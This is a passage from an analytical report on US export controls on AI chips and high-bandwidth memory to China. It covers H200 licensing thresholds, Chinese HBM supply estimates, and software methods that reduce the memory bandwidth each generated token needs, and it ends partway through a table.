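The H200 is well under both ceilings, at 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* puts the MI325X at about 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, 1 percent below the first ceiling and 8 percent below the second. The B200 is over both, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. BIS appears to have set the limits to fit the H200 and MI325X, which it had already decided to allow, without calculating how much bandwidth would be dangerous.

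Total DRAM bandwidth is the bandwidth between the processor and all its DRAM, whether HBM in the same package or GDDR on the circuit board. It therefore covers more than the December 2024 control on memory stacks, which a designer can avoid by switching to GDDR. The exporter must count any memory traffic it doesn't report as interconnect bandwidth as DRAM bandwidth, so it can't leave that traffic out of both figures. But the rule doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth. A designer could in principle place some of the memory at the far end of a fast link, report that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, and stay under 6,500 GB/s.

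The two ceilings also don't stop a manufacturer from dividing a large chip. The B200 is two processor dies joined together. A chip with one die and half the memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, which is under both ceilings. Two of these chips would match a B200. BIS's older limits on TPP per square millimeter address this problem for arithmetic, but the January rule has no per-area limit on either TPP or bandwidth.

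What stands in the way of such a chip is the rule's commercial conditions. BIS said that the policy covers chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also requires that a product's exports to China and Macau make up no more than half of its US sales, counted in TPP. A chip that NVIDIA made only for China, like the H20, would have no US sales, and half of nothing is nothing. (It makes little difference that BIS counts TPP here and not bandwidth, because the comparison is between units of the same product.)

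The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay orders from US customers, that the chips are not for military use, and that the buyer screens remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, and memory capacity. The favorable policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel to China through the United States, where the government can have them tested and collect its 25 percent.

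*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the two thresholds as proxies for the ability to train advanced AI. The calculations in the earlier sections support this for TPP, but for bandwidth they support it mainly when the training is reinforcement learning. The bandwidth threshold is a better proxy for how many tokens a data center can generate.

### Exceeding both limits, or either one

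A rule with two limits can restrict only chips that exceed both, or any chip that exceeds either one. This choice matters more than the exact thresholds. The table below applies both versions to three NVIDIA chips, using a TPP of 4,800 and the reported memory threshold of 1,400 GB/s. The L40S is a data-center chip that uses graphics memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Restricted if over both limits | Restricted if over either limit |
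|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| L40S | 5,864 | 864 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

If a rule restricts only chips that exceed both limits, a manufacturer can avoid it by reducing whichever specification its customers will miss least. The October 2022 rule worked this way, which is how NVIDIA's A800 and H800 avoided it. Buyers can also combine chips, for example by using L40S chips to process prompts and H20s to generate answers. A data center could then perform well in both phases without any restricted chips.

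The drawback of the stricter version is that it also covers chips that are good at only one thing, such as the L40S, which some buyers use for graphics. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting each limit higher, but then a manufacturer can design a chip that is just below both. The April 2025 requirement seems to address this for memory and interconnect bandwidth, since the word "combination" suggests that a chip could exceed a limit on the two together while staying under the limit on each.

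The words "and" and "or" are easy to misread in these rules. The January 2026 rule joins its ceilings with "and", but it is of the stricter type because the ceilings are conditions for favorable treatment. A chip must be under both to qualify, so exceeding either one brings back the presumption of denial. Anyone drafting a rule should check the wording against a chip like the H20, which is low on one measure and high on the other.

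### What happened to the H200 sales

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the Chinese government was also limiting imports. In August it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

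On November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, announced that NVIDIA had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) also reported the halt. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

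AsiaOne's November report also says about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price, so NVIDIA can't have booked most of them as sales in that quarter. If the number is right, Beijing's limits are now holding back more chips than Washington's.

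Congress may soon tighten the rules. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures, including the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defense bill. Beijing called the US curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed agreed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. As of December 5 Congress had not passed the bill.

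The effect of the final text depends heavily on how it defines a comparable chip. If it uses TPP alone, NVIDIA could make a Blackwell version of the H20, with low processing power but Blackwell's full memory. If it uses the January ceilings, the half-size B200 described above would be allowed. A definition that names the chip generation would cover both chips, but lawyers would have to update it for each new generation.

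### HBM as a sign of an AI chip

Limits on specifications work only if someone knows the specifications. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a customer's processor is for. This is why the January 2025 rule has foundries presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100's processor has 80 billion.)

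BIS planned to relax this test's transistor limit over time, but only for packages without HBM. Their limit rises to 35 billion for exports from 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, while the limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. This is presumably because ordinary processors gain transistors every few years, while HBM remains rare outside AI chips and supercomputers. BIS is using HBM here as a clue to a chip's purpose rather than limiting memory.

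In November 2026 BIS limited who can use the transistor test. Designers based in or owned from a country of concern (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5), and designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, can no longer rely on it and now need BIS to approve or authorize them as designers. According to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces that were each below the transistor limit. The report warns that the change could hurt Korean foundries and packaging companies, six of which are among the 24 companies worldwide that BIS had approved to count transistors.

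The same revision restricted remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the revision was meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center, or a group of linked data centers, will use its chips to provide more than 12 million points of TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

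This threshold counts only arithmetic, so the memory bandwidth it allows depends on the chip. An operator can provide up to 757 H200s, with a combined bandwidth of about 3,600 TB/s, or up to 85 Rubins, with about 1,600 TB/s. In theory, the H200s could generate about 110 billion tokens a day running the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example. Judging by its scores, the H20 isn't on the list of AI processors the control covers, so it wouldn't count toward the threshold. BIS had set bandwidth ceilings for sales to China ten months earlier but did not add one for chips that Chinese companies rent.

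Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access control also excludes HBM sold on its own. The firm adds that BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the second exception for memory stacks is probably still in force.

### Whether to sell memory-rich chips

The main argument for selling H200s is that doing so keeps China's AI industry dependent on American technology. Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

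But this only works if China lets its companies buy, and in 2026 it mostly didn't. AsiaOne reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power. Years of US restrictions may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, as supporters of sales can argue, but a few months of permitted sales did not reverse that. Beijing was also pushing for domestic chips while the H200 was available, which weakens the common warning that a ban will push China to develop its own.

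The administration also argued that the sales would benefit American taxpayers. If the 25 percent applied to the full price, the $2.4 billion in sales brought in about $600 million for the government. That is small compared with what the leading American AI companies spend on computing.

The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, which has almost nine times its TPP but only four times its memory bandwidth. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong therefore have as much TPP as 68,000 Rubins but as much bandwidth as 150,000. Some people argue that the H200 is old enough to sell safely, and that the H20 was weaker still, but if they compare only TPP, they will underestimate how much an older chip helps with decode and reinforcement learning.

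Critics of the sales want to deny Chinese AI developers computing power and preserve the American lead. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The word "loophole" fits the H20, which complied with a rule written without such a chip in mind, better than it fits the H200, whose sale BIS chose to allow with conditions.

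Critics can reply that conditions work only to the extent that they are enforced. IAPS subtitled its analysis "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up approvals. Laboratory tests can confirm that a chip is an H200, but they can't show who is using it a year later.

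The critics' most concrete argument is that selling H200s to China uses scarce HBM that could go into chips for American data centers. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, so 600,000 of them contain 3.6 million stacks, enough for 450,000 B200s. The January rule partly addresses this by requiring the exporter to certify that its sales won't delay American orders for its own advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from them. But the certification doesn't mention memory factories, and it doesn't protect American buyers who order from a different chipmaker that needs the same HBM.

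## Checking whether the controls have held: Chinese supply of high-bandwidth memory

Judging a control on a component takes two estimates: how many finished products the target country made anyway, and how many it would have made without the control. For the US control on HBM, the first estimate is:

accelerators = (stacks in stock + stacks leaked + stacks made in China) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

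Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after a factory joins the memory to the processor. The formula holds only while memory is the scarcest part, because extra stacks go unused if processors run out first. Chinese companies publish almost none of these numbers, and most of the available figures trace back to a few sources.

### The stock bought before the control

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, from April 2025, estimated the stock at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best AI chip at the time. Five months later, the same firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributed 11.4 million of those stacks to direct supply from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. The rest came from other suppliers and by other routes.

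Two older estimates are consistent with this. In December 2024, the analyst Ray Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that China accounted for 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue that year, but that Chinese AI chips used only 1 percent of the world's HBM. Samsung was one of the two largest producers, so Chinese buyers must have been storing most of what they bought.

Later estimates use the same total. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, attribute all 13 million stacks to Samsung, with 6 million in the nine months when US officials were signaling that controls would come and 7 million in the final month. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million. These estimates only weakly confirm the total, because they probably rest on SemiAnalysis' work.

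Six million stacks in nine months is about 670,000 a month. At that rate, buying the 7 million stacks from the final month would have taken more than ten months. BIS's four-week delay may therefore have postponed the shortage by most of a year.

### From stacks to accelerators

The Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of 16 GB and has 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. For the whole stock, the calculation is:

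- 13 million stacks ÷ 8 = 1.6 million accelerators
- 1.6 million × 80 percent packaging yield = 1.3 million accelerators
- 1.3 million × 3.2 TB/s = 4.2 million TB/s, the bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s

The published figure of 1.6 million, on the first line, is based on the assumptions that no package fails and that every stack goes into a 910C. The 80 percent yield is Epoch AI's assumption.

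Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough to build another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks. By its estimate, Huawei had already used 7.6 million of these, allowing for failed packages, to build about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs.

That last number is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large ones. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stock instead of 80, the remainder would supply only 150,000 chips.

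### Leakage and prices

According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), The Information reported in November 2026 that restricted memory was reaching China through the exclusion for co-packaged chips. The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, gives no shipment volumes and mentions no seizures, and the publication called the full extent unclear. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules.

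Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) quotes a broker in Shenzhen who said that one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. This is one person's account, but it fits what two other people told Reuters, that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at the broker's price, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the entire chip.

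Buyers who pay that much are clearly short of memory. But memory has become scarce and expensive worldwide, so the control explains only part of the rise. The gap between the Chinese price and the contract price elsewhere on the same date would better measure the control's effect.

Epoch AI has published the main estimate of volumes, which it calls highly speculative. The estimate assumes that unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue came from sales of restricted HBM at $15 per gigabyte, which would be enough memory for roughly 150,000 accelerators in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. A 24 GB stack at that price costs $360, which matches the broker's price from a year ago, but a $4,000 stack works out to $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors' prices rose even roughly as much, the same revenue would represent far less memory.

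### What CXMT is making

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world. It had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2 when the US rule came out, according to Wang. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February 2026 that it was still making HBM2 and was reportedly skipping a generation.

In late August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT had started making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", which means making chips before the manufacturing process is fully proven, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. On October 28, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

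The yield figures also come from Reuters, whose two anonymous sources said that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met their specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT did not comment. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) repeats these numbers and credits Reuters, while EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) repeats them without citing a source, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence.

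At those yields, SK Hynix gets 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable units from the same number of attempts. The gap may be easier to close than it looks, because losses compound as dies are stacked. Suppose all the losses happened while joining eight dies, and each die had the same chance of being joined correctly. A 25 percent yield would then imply a success rate of 84 percent per die, and a 70 percent yield would imply 96 percent. Raising CXMT's success rate per die from 84 to 90 percent would lift its yield from 25 to 43 percent. Reuters doesn't say at which stage CXMT loses its chips, so this is only an illustration.

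Reports differ on whether any of this is volume production. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote on November 25 that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. EconoTimes reported in December that limited production was under way. Both can be true, since a company can sell a few thousand stacks without reaching volume. Counterpoint Research data cited by Reuters support Downing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had 50, 33 and 18 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. These rounded shares leave at most half a percent for everyone else, assuming that Counterpoint counted Chinese sales.

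The forecasts for 2026 are harder to reconcile:

| Forecast of Chinese HBM in 2026 | Stacks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million | 250,000–300,000, with eight stacks each |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 7 million | 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 1 million, in finished Huawei chips | 240,000, with four stacks each |

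Grunewald and Akula write "dies", but their arithmetic works only if they mean stacks. They expected mostly HBM3 and call their figures highly uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator. These two timing assumptions reduce the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

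If Reuters is right, even Epoch AI's number looks high. With a five-month lag, memory from the HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in November would not be in finished accelerators until April 2027. The 240,000 chips would have to use memory from earlier production runs, and Downing's account suggests there were few of those.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. Grunewald and Akula thought that either CXMT or Huawei and its partners might make it. More than a year later, Downing reported that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source.

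Some of this memory may not be HBM. Epoch AI examined a purported photograph of the Ascend 950PR, a Huawei chip designed for prefill, and concluded that the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. It is probably more like LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities.

The 950DT, designed for decode, does use HBM. Epoch AI attributes most of that memory to CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer. The chip's four stacks have to deliver a combined 4 TB/s, or 1,000 GB/s each, which is about halfway between standard HBM3 (819 GB/s) and HBM3E (1,200 GB/s). One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. By this rough comparison, CXMT's memory would barely meet the chip's specification, or miss it.

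The Information reported in November that Huawei has also told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If Huawei's own-brand stacks turn out to contain Korean dies, counting them as domestic production would mistake leakage for Chinese capacity. A teardown can settle where the dies came from, and one of the 910C found Korean HBM.

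### The equipment that limits output

CXMT has ample ordinary DRAM capacity. Patel and colleagues put it at just over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and calculated that less than half of such capacity could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its production lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis' estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put its HBM allocation at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026, still under 9 percent of its total.

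Conversion requires the etching and thinning machines that BIS restricted in December 2024, plus machines to fill the etched holes with metal and others to bond the dies together. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the filling machines but not the bonding machines or etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List, which would have required suppliers to get a license for each sale. The US never added it, which Grunewald and Akula blame on lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron.

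CXMT's overall growth is limited by lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shilov (2026), in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*, writes that the remaining condition is having enough immersion lithography machines. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, describes access to advanced tools as the bottleneck in the company's later plans. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis in which CXMT's stock of HBM equipment lasts through 2026 or 2027. The equipment controls should therefore constrain CXMT more after that. For now, poor yields probably reduce China's HBM output more than equipment shortages do, since the same wafers would produce almost three times as much HBM at SK Hynix's yield.

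### Huawei's accelerators in 2026

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year, counting all the sources of memory. The last column below shows Epoch AI's count of each chip multiplied by that chip's bandwidth.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR | 750,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 910C | Stock from 2024 and leakage in 2025 | 430,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
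| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 950DT | Leakage in 2026 | 80,000 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 3.9 |

Only a quarter of the bandwidth comes from Chinese HBM, and that estimate may be too high, for the reasons given above. Foreign HBM supplies 44 percent. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of that total comes from a report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR, so the match is weak evidence of what Huawei built.

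These chips equal 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to sell in 2026. They equal about 1.15 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have a combined memory bandwidth of 2.9 million TB/s, three-quarters that of Huawei's output for the year. If Beijing let them in, they would undo much of what the export control on HBM stacks has achieved.

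### What would have happened without the control

Patel and colleagues estimated how many Ascend chips Huawei would have made with as much HBM as it could use. Their estimate for 2025 was 1,175,000 instead of 805,000. For 2026, it was more than 5 million 910Cs instead of 300,000.

The 2026 figure is too high an estimate of what would have happened without the control. Five million 910Cs need 40 million stacks, even with no packaging losses. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, most with eight stacks each, and to use 52 percent of the world's HBM. Those figures imply world output of about 90 million stacks. Chinese buyers would have needed almost half of that in a year when NVIDIA itself was short of HBM.

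A cautious alternative is to assume that without the control they would have kept buying 670,000 stacks a month. That is 8 million a year, enough for 800,000 910Cs after packaging losses, compared with the 510,000 chips in the table that use foreign memory. The control would then have deprived Huawei of about 300,000 accelerators in 2026. The true number is probably higher, though a loss of several million is hard to believe. Demand for AI chips has grown enormously since 2024, and Huawei would presumably have put HBM in many of the 750,000 chips that now lack it.

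Epoch AI expects the stock of memory bought before the control to run out during 2026, which would make 2027 the first full year in which China cannot draw on it.

### Bottleneck or stimulus

Many analysts conclude from this record that the control made memory the bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production. Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's processors, had enough capacity to make millions more. They also note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools. Huawei later designed an accelerator without HBM. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory costs rose. Popa adds that sales at one of these companies, Cambricon, missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

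All this shows that HBM is scarce in China. It is weaker evidence that the control caused the scarcity, because HBM is scarce everywhere. The unofficial price premium is the best sign that Chinese buyers are worse off than others.

Others can read the same record as the start of a Chinese HBM industry that the control helped create. Before 2024, Chinese memory makers had neglected HBM because they saw little market for it, and Samsung met the demand there was. Now CXMT's customers have no legal alternative, so it can sell memory that is slower and more expensive than its rivals', even though most of what it makes fails inspection. In December 2024 Wang expected the company to need six to eight years to catch up with the most advanced HBM of the time. Less than two years later it was sending out HBM3E samples, although they were not as good as the original. Wang also forecast that China would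 feel the shortage from late 2025 or 2026, which was about right.

Here too there are rival explanations. Reuters' sources said CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, so it may have decided to do so before the rule, though perhaps not before rumors of one. A Chinese state fund that started in May 2024 put $2 billion into the company. Sherri Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, reports that high prices for ordinary memory have given CXMT more money to expand into HBM. But high prices also give it a reason to keep using its wafers for ordinary memory, which wastes far fewer of them.

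Both readings can be true, for different years. A control can cost Huawei accelerators in 2026 and give it a better domestic supplier in 2030. Several kinds of evidence would help to weigh one against the other:

- **Unused processors.** If SMIC has finished Ascend dies in storage, memory is the bottleneck. If it doesn't, more HBM would not have produced many more chips.
- **CXMT's orders for HBM equipment, by month.** A jump after December 2024 would support the second reading. A steady rise from early 2024 would point to state policy or the AI boom. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026, according to EconoTimes, so its filings may show some of this.
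- **CXMT's progress in ordinary DRAM.** No US rule keeps foreign DDR5 out of China. If CXMT is catching up just as fast there, the HBM control can't be the main reason for its progress.
- **Teardowns of the 950DT.** Chinese dies in large numbers would show that domestic supply is real, and Korean dies would show that the control is leaking.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese producers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then Huawei's weak processors would limit its computing power more than its memory supply would, so restricting HBM would benefit the United States less than it does now.

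## Estimating how far software and other memory can replace high-bandwidth memory

A limit on memory bandwidth caps the bytes a chip can read each second. The amount of AI output this allows depends on how many bytes must be read per token, which developers have cut by a factor of 30 to 40 since 2023, according to the estimate below. Some chips get bandwidth from memory other than HBM, though most of these alternatives have much less capacity or speed.

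### Fewer bits per weight

In 2023 developers usually stored each weight in 16 bits. 4-bit quantization stores each weight in 4 bits instead, which cuts the weight data read during decode to a quarter. The software splits the weights into small groups, keeps one scale factor for each group, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels.

Using 8-bit numbers reduces a model's accuracy almost not at all. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, to 8-bit integers and got accuracy comparable to the official version's on 16 benchmarks. Using 4 bits takes more care. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the experts' weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training so that the model adapts to the rounding errors. Current chips process these 4-bit weights no faster than 8-bit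 ones, so for now the only benefit is in memory.

Quantization below 4 bits probably offers little further gain. In the doctoral thesis *Compression Trinity*, Mozaffari (2026) compares quantization with sparsity, which sets some of the weights to zero, on Llama 2 7B. Fourfold compression by quantization reduced accuracy less than twofold compression by sparsity. At eightfold compression, either method alone ruined the model, and only combinations of methods kept most of its ability.

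### A smaller cache

The KV cache has shrunk far more than the weights. The developer DeepSeek has published enough figures to follow this through its own models:

| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the V3 figure. The rest follow from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which gives 890 bytes for the newest model and calls this a 437-fold reduction since V1.

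DeepSeek-V1 already needed fairly little memory per token because it used grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B also uses it and would otherwise need 2.6 MB per token instead of 0.33 MB. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers per token and layer instead of the keys and values for all the heads. The chip doesn't have to rebuild the full keys and values at every step because, as *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, the matrices that would do so can be merged into others that the model needs anyway.

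V4 also merges the entries of several neighboring tokens into one, and V4.1 lets some layers reuse the cache of an earlier layer. These savings multiply because they separately reduce the size of each entry, the number of entries, and the number of layers that store them. Storing the main cache in 4 bits instead of 8 nearly halves it again. A conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up 43 GB with Llama 3 70B and 0.12 GB with V4.1-Flash, plus a small separate cache for the most recent tokens that stops growing after a fixed length.

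DeepSeek reports little or no loss of quality from these changes. The main drawback is that a developer has to design and train a new model around them, so an operator can't apply them to an existing model like Llama 3 70B with a software update.

*XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for existing models that saves memory by doing more arithmetic. It stores the input to each layer instead of the keys and values, which it recalculates from the input when needed. The input takes half as much space and tolerates rounding to very few bits. The paper reports memory savings of up to 7.7 times with almost no loss of accuracy, and 10 to 12.5 times for a version that stores only the differences between layers. The advantage is smaller for models with grouped-query attention, whose keys and values already take up less space than the input. For those models, the second version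 saved 6.7 times.

On today's chips, XQuant saves memory capacity more reliably than it saves time. For each earlier token, Llama 2 7B needs 4 × 4,096² operations per layer, or about 67 million, to recalculate the keys and values. That takes 68 nanoseconds at an H100's peak 16-bit speed, while reading the uncompressed keys and values takes 5 nanoseconds. With one user, the arithmetic circuits are idle long enough to recalculate about 1,900 tokens of context per step without adding time. Recalculating more than that slows the chip down. Tomar and colleagues expect recalculation to compare better with reading from memory as arithmetic gets faster relative to memory.

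### Reading only some of the weights

Mixture-of-experts models have become much sparser since Mixtral, which uses 28 percent of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, or 3 percent. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion and uses 16 billion when generating text and 8 billion when reading a prompt. But memory still has to hold every expert, and a chip serving many users reads most of them on each step.

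V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters, a quarter of its total, in lookup tables that the server can keep in ordinary memory instead of HBM. Only the last few tokens of text determine which entries the model needs, so the server can fetch them before the chip needs them. Based on the published dimensions, each token requires 12 KB from the tables, which takes almost no bandwidth.

### Several tokens per pass

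In speculative decoding, the main model accepts a small draft model's guesses up to the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule leaves the main model's output statistically unchanged, so accuracy does not fall. The saving depends on how predictable the text is. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a new draft model with Qwen3-4B and averaged 5.6 tokens per pass of the main model on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 in conversation.

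The gain in commercial service is smaller. When DeepSeek deployed DSpark for V4, it generated each user's text 57 to 85 percent faster at the same total throughput. Part of the difference arises because the earlier system already guessed one token ahead, but load explains more of it. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) notes that checking an extra guess adds almost no time with few users but a lot once the chip is compute-bound. DSpark therefore checks fewer guesses when the system is busy. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports using DSpark for a 285-billion-weight model on Huawei's Ascend 910C, so chips short of modern HBM can benefit too.

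Speculation works less well with mixture-of-experts models, because each guessed token may need different experts. If Qwen3-30B-A3B chose its experts at random, checking six tokens at once would require reading 41 experts instead of 8, which is five times the reading for at most six times the output. In practice, tokens share more experts than they would under random choice. Saxena, Tsai and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* that checking took two to three times as long as an ordinary pass, and that speculation sometimes made the model up to 1.5 times slower overall.

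Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, tried to find the best any method could do. They used timings from a single A100 to calculate the ideal number of guesses at each point in a text whose correct continuation they already knew. Even this ideal method often stopped early, because unlikely guesses brought in too many new experts. But the number of experts is an imperfect guide to how long a pass takes. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that software that avoids reading the same expert twice also reads at a lower effective bandwidth, so it saves time only when a pass covers enough tokens.

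These results come from small batches, while DeepSeek's gains come from a busy service. There, other users' tokens already require most of the experts, so an extra guessed token adds few bytes to read from memory, though it still adds arithmetic.

Set block decoding needs no draft model. Gat, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2025), in *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator*, trained two 8-billion-weight models to fill in a block of blank future tokens in any order, starting with the most predictable ones. This took 70 billion tokens of extra training. With a cautious setting, the models needed about a third as many passes and scored roughly as well as before. A less cautious setting made them slightly faster, but the Llama model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 33 to 23 percent.

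### Multiplying the savings

The combined effect depends on how many people share the chips. The table below starts with the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, running on eight H200s with 8,192 tokens per sequence. Its weights and cache are both 16-bit, as an operator might have run it in 2023. Each row adds one change and gives the gigabytes read per token written. The last two rows replace the model with one the size of V4.1-Flash, assuming all its weights take 4 bits.

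| Change | One user (GB per token) | Many users (GB per token) |
|---|---|---|
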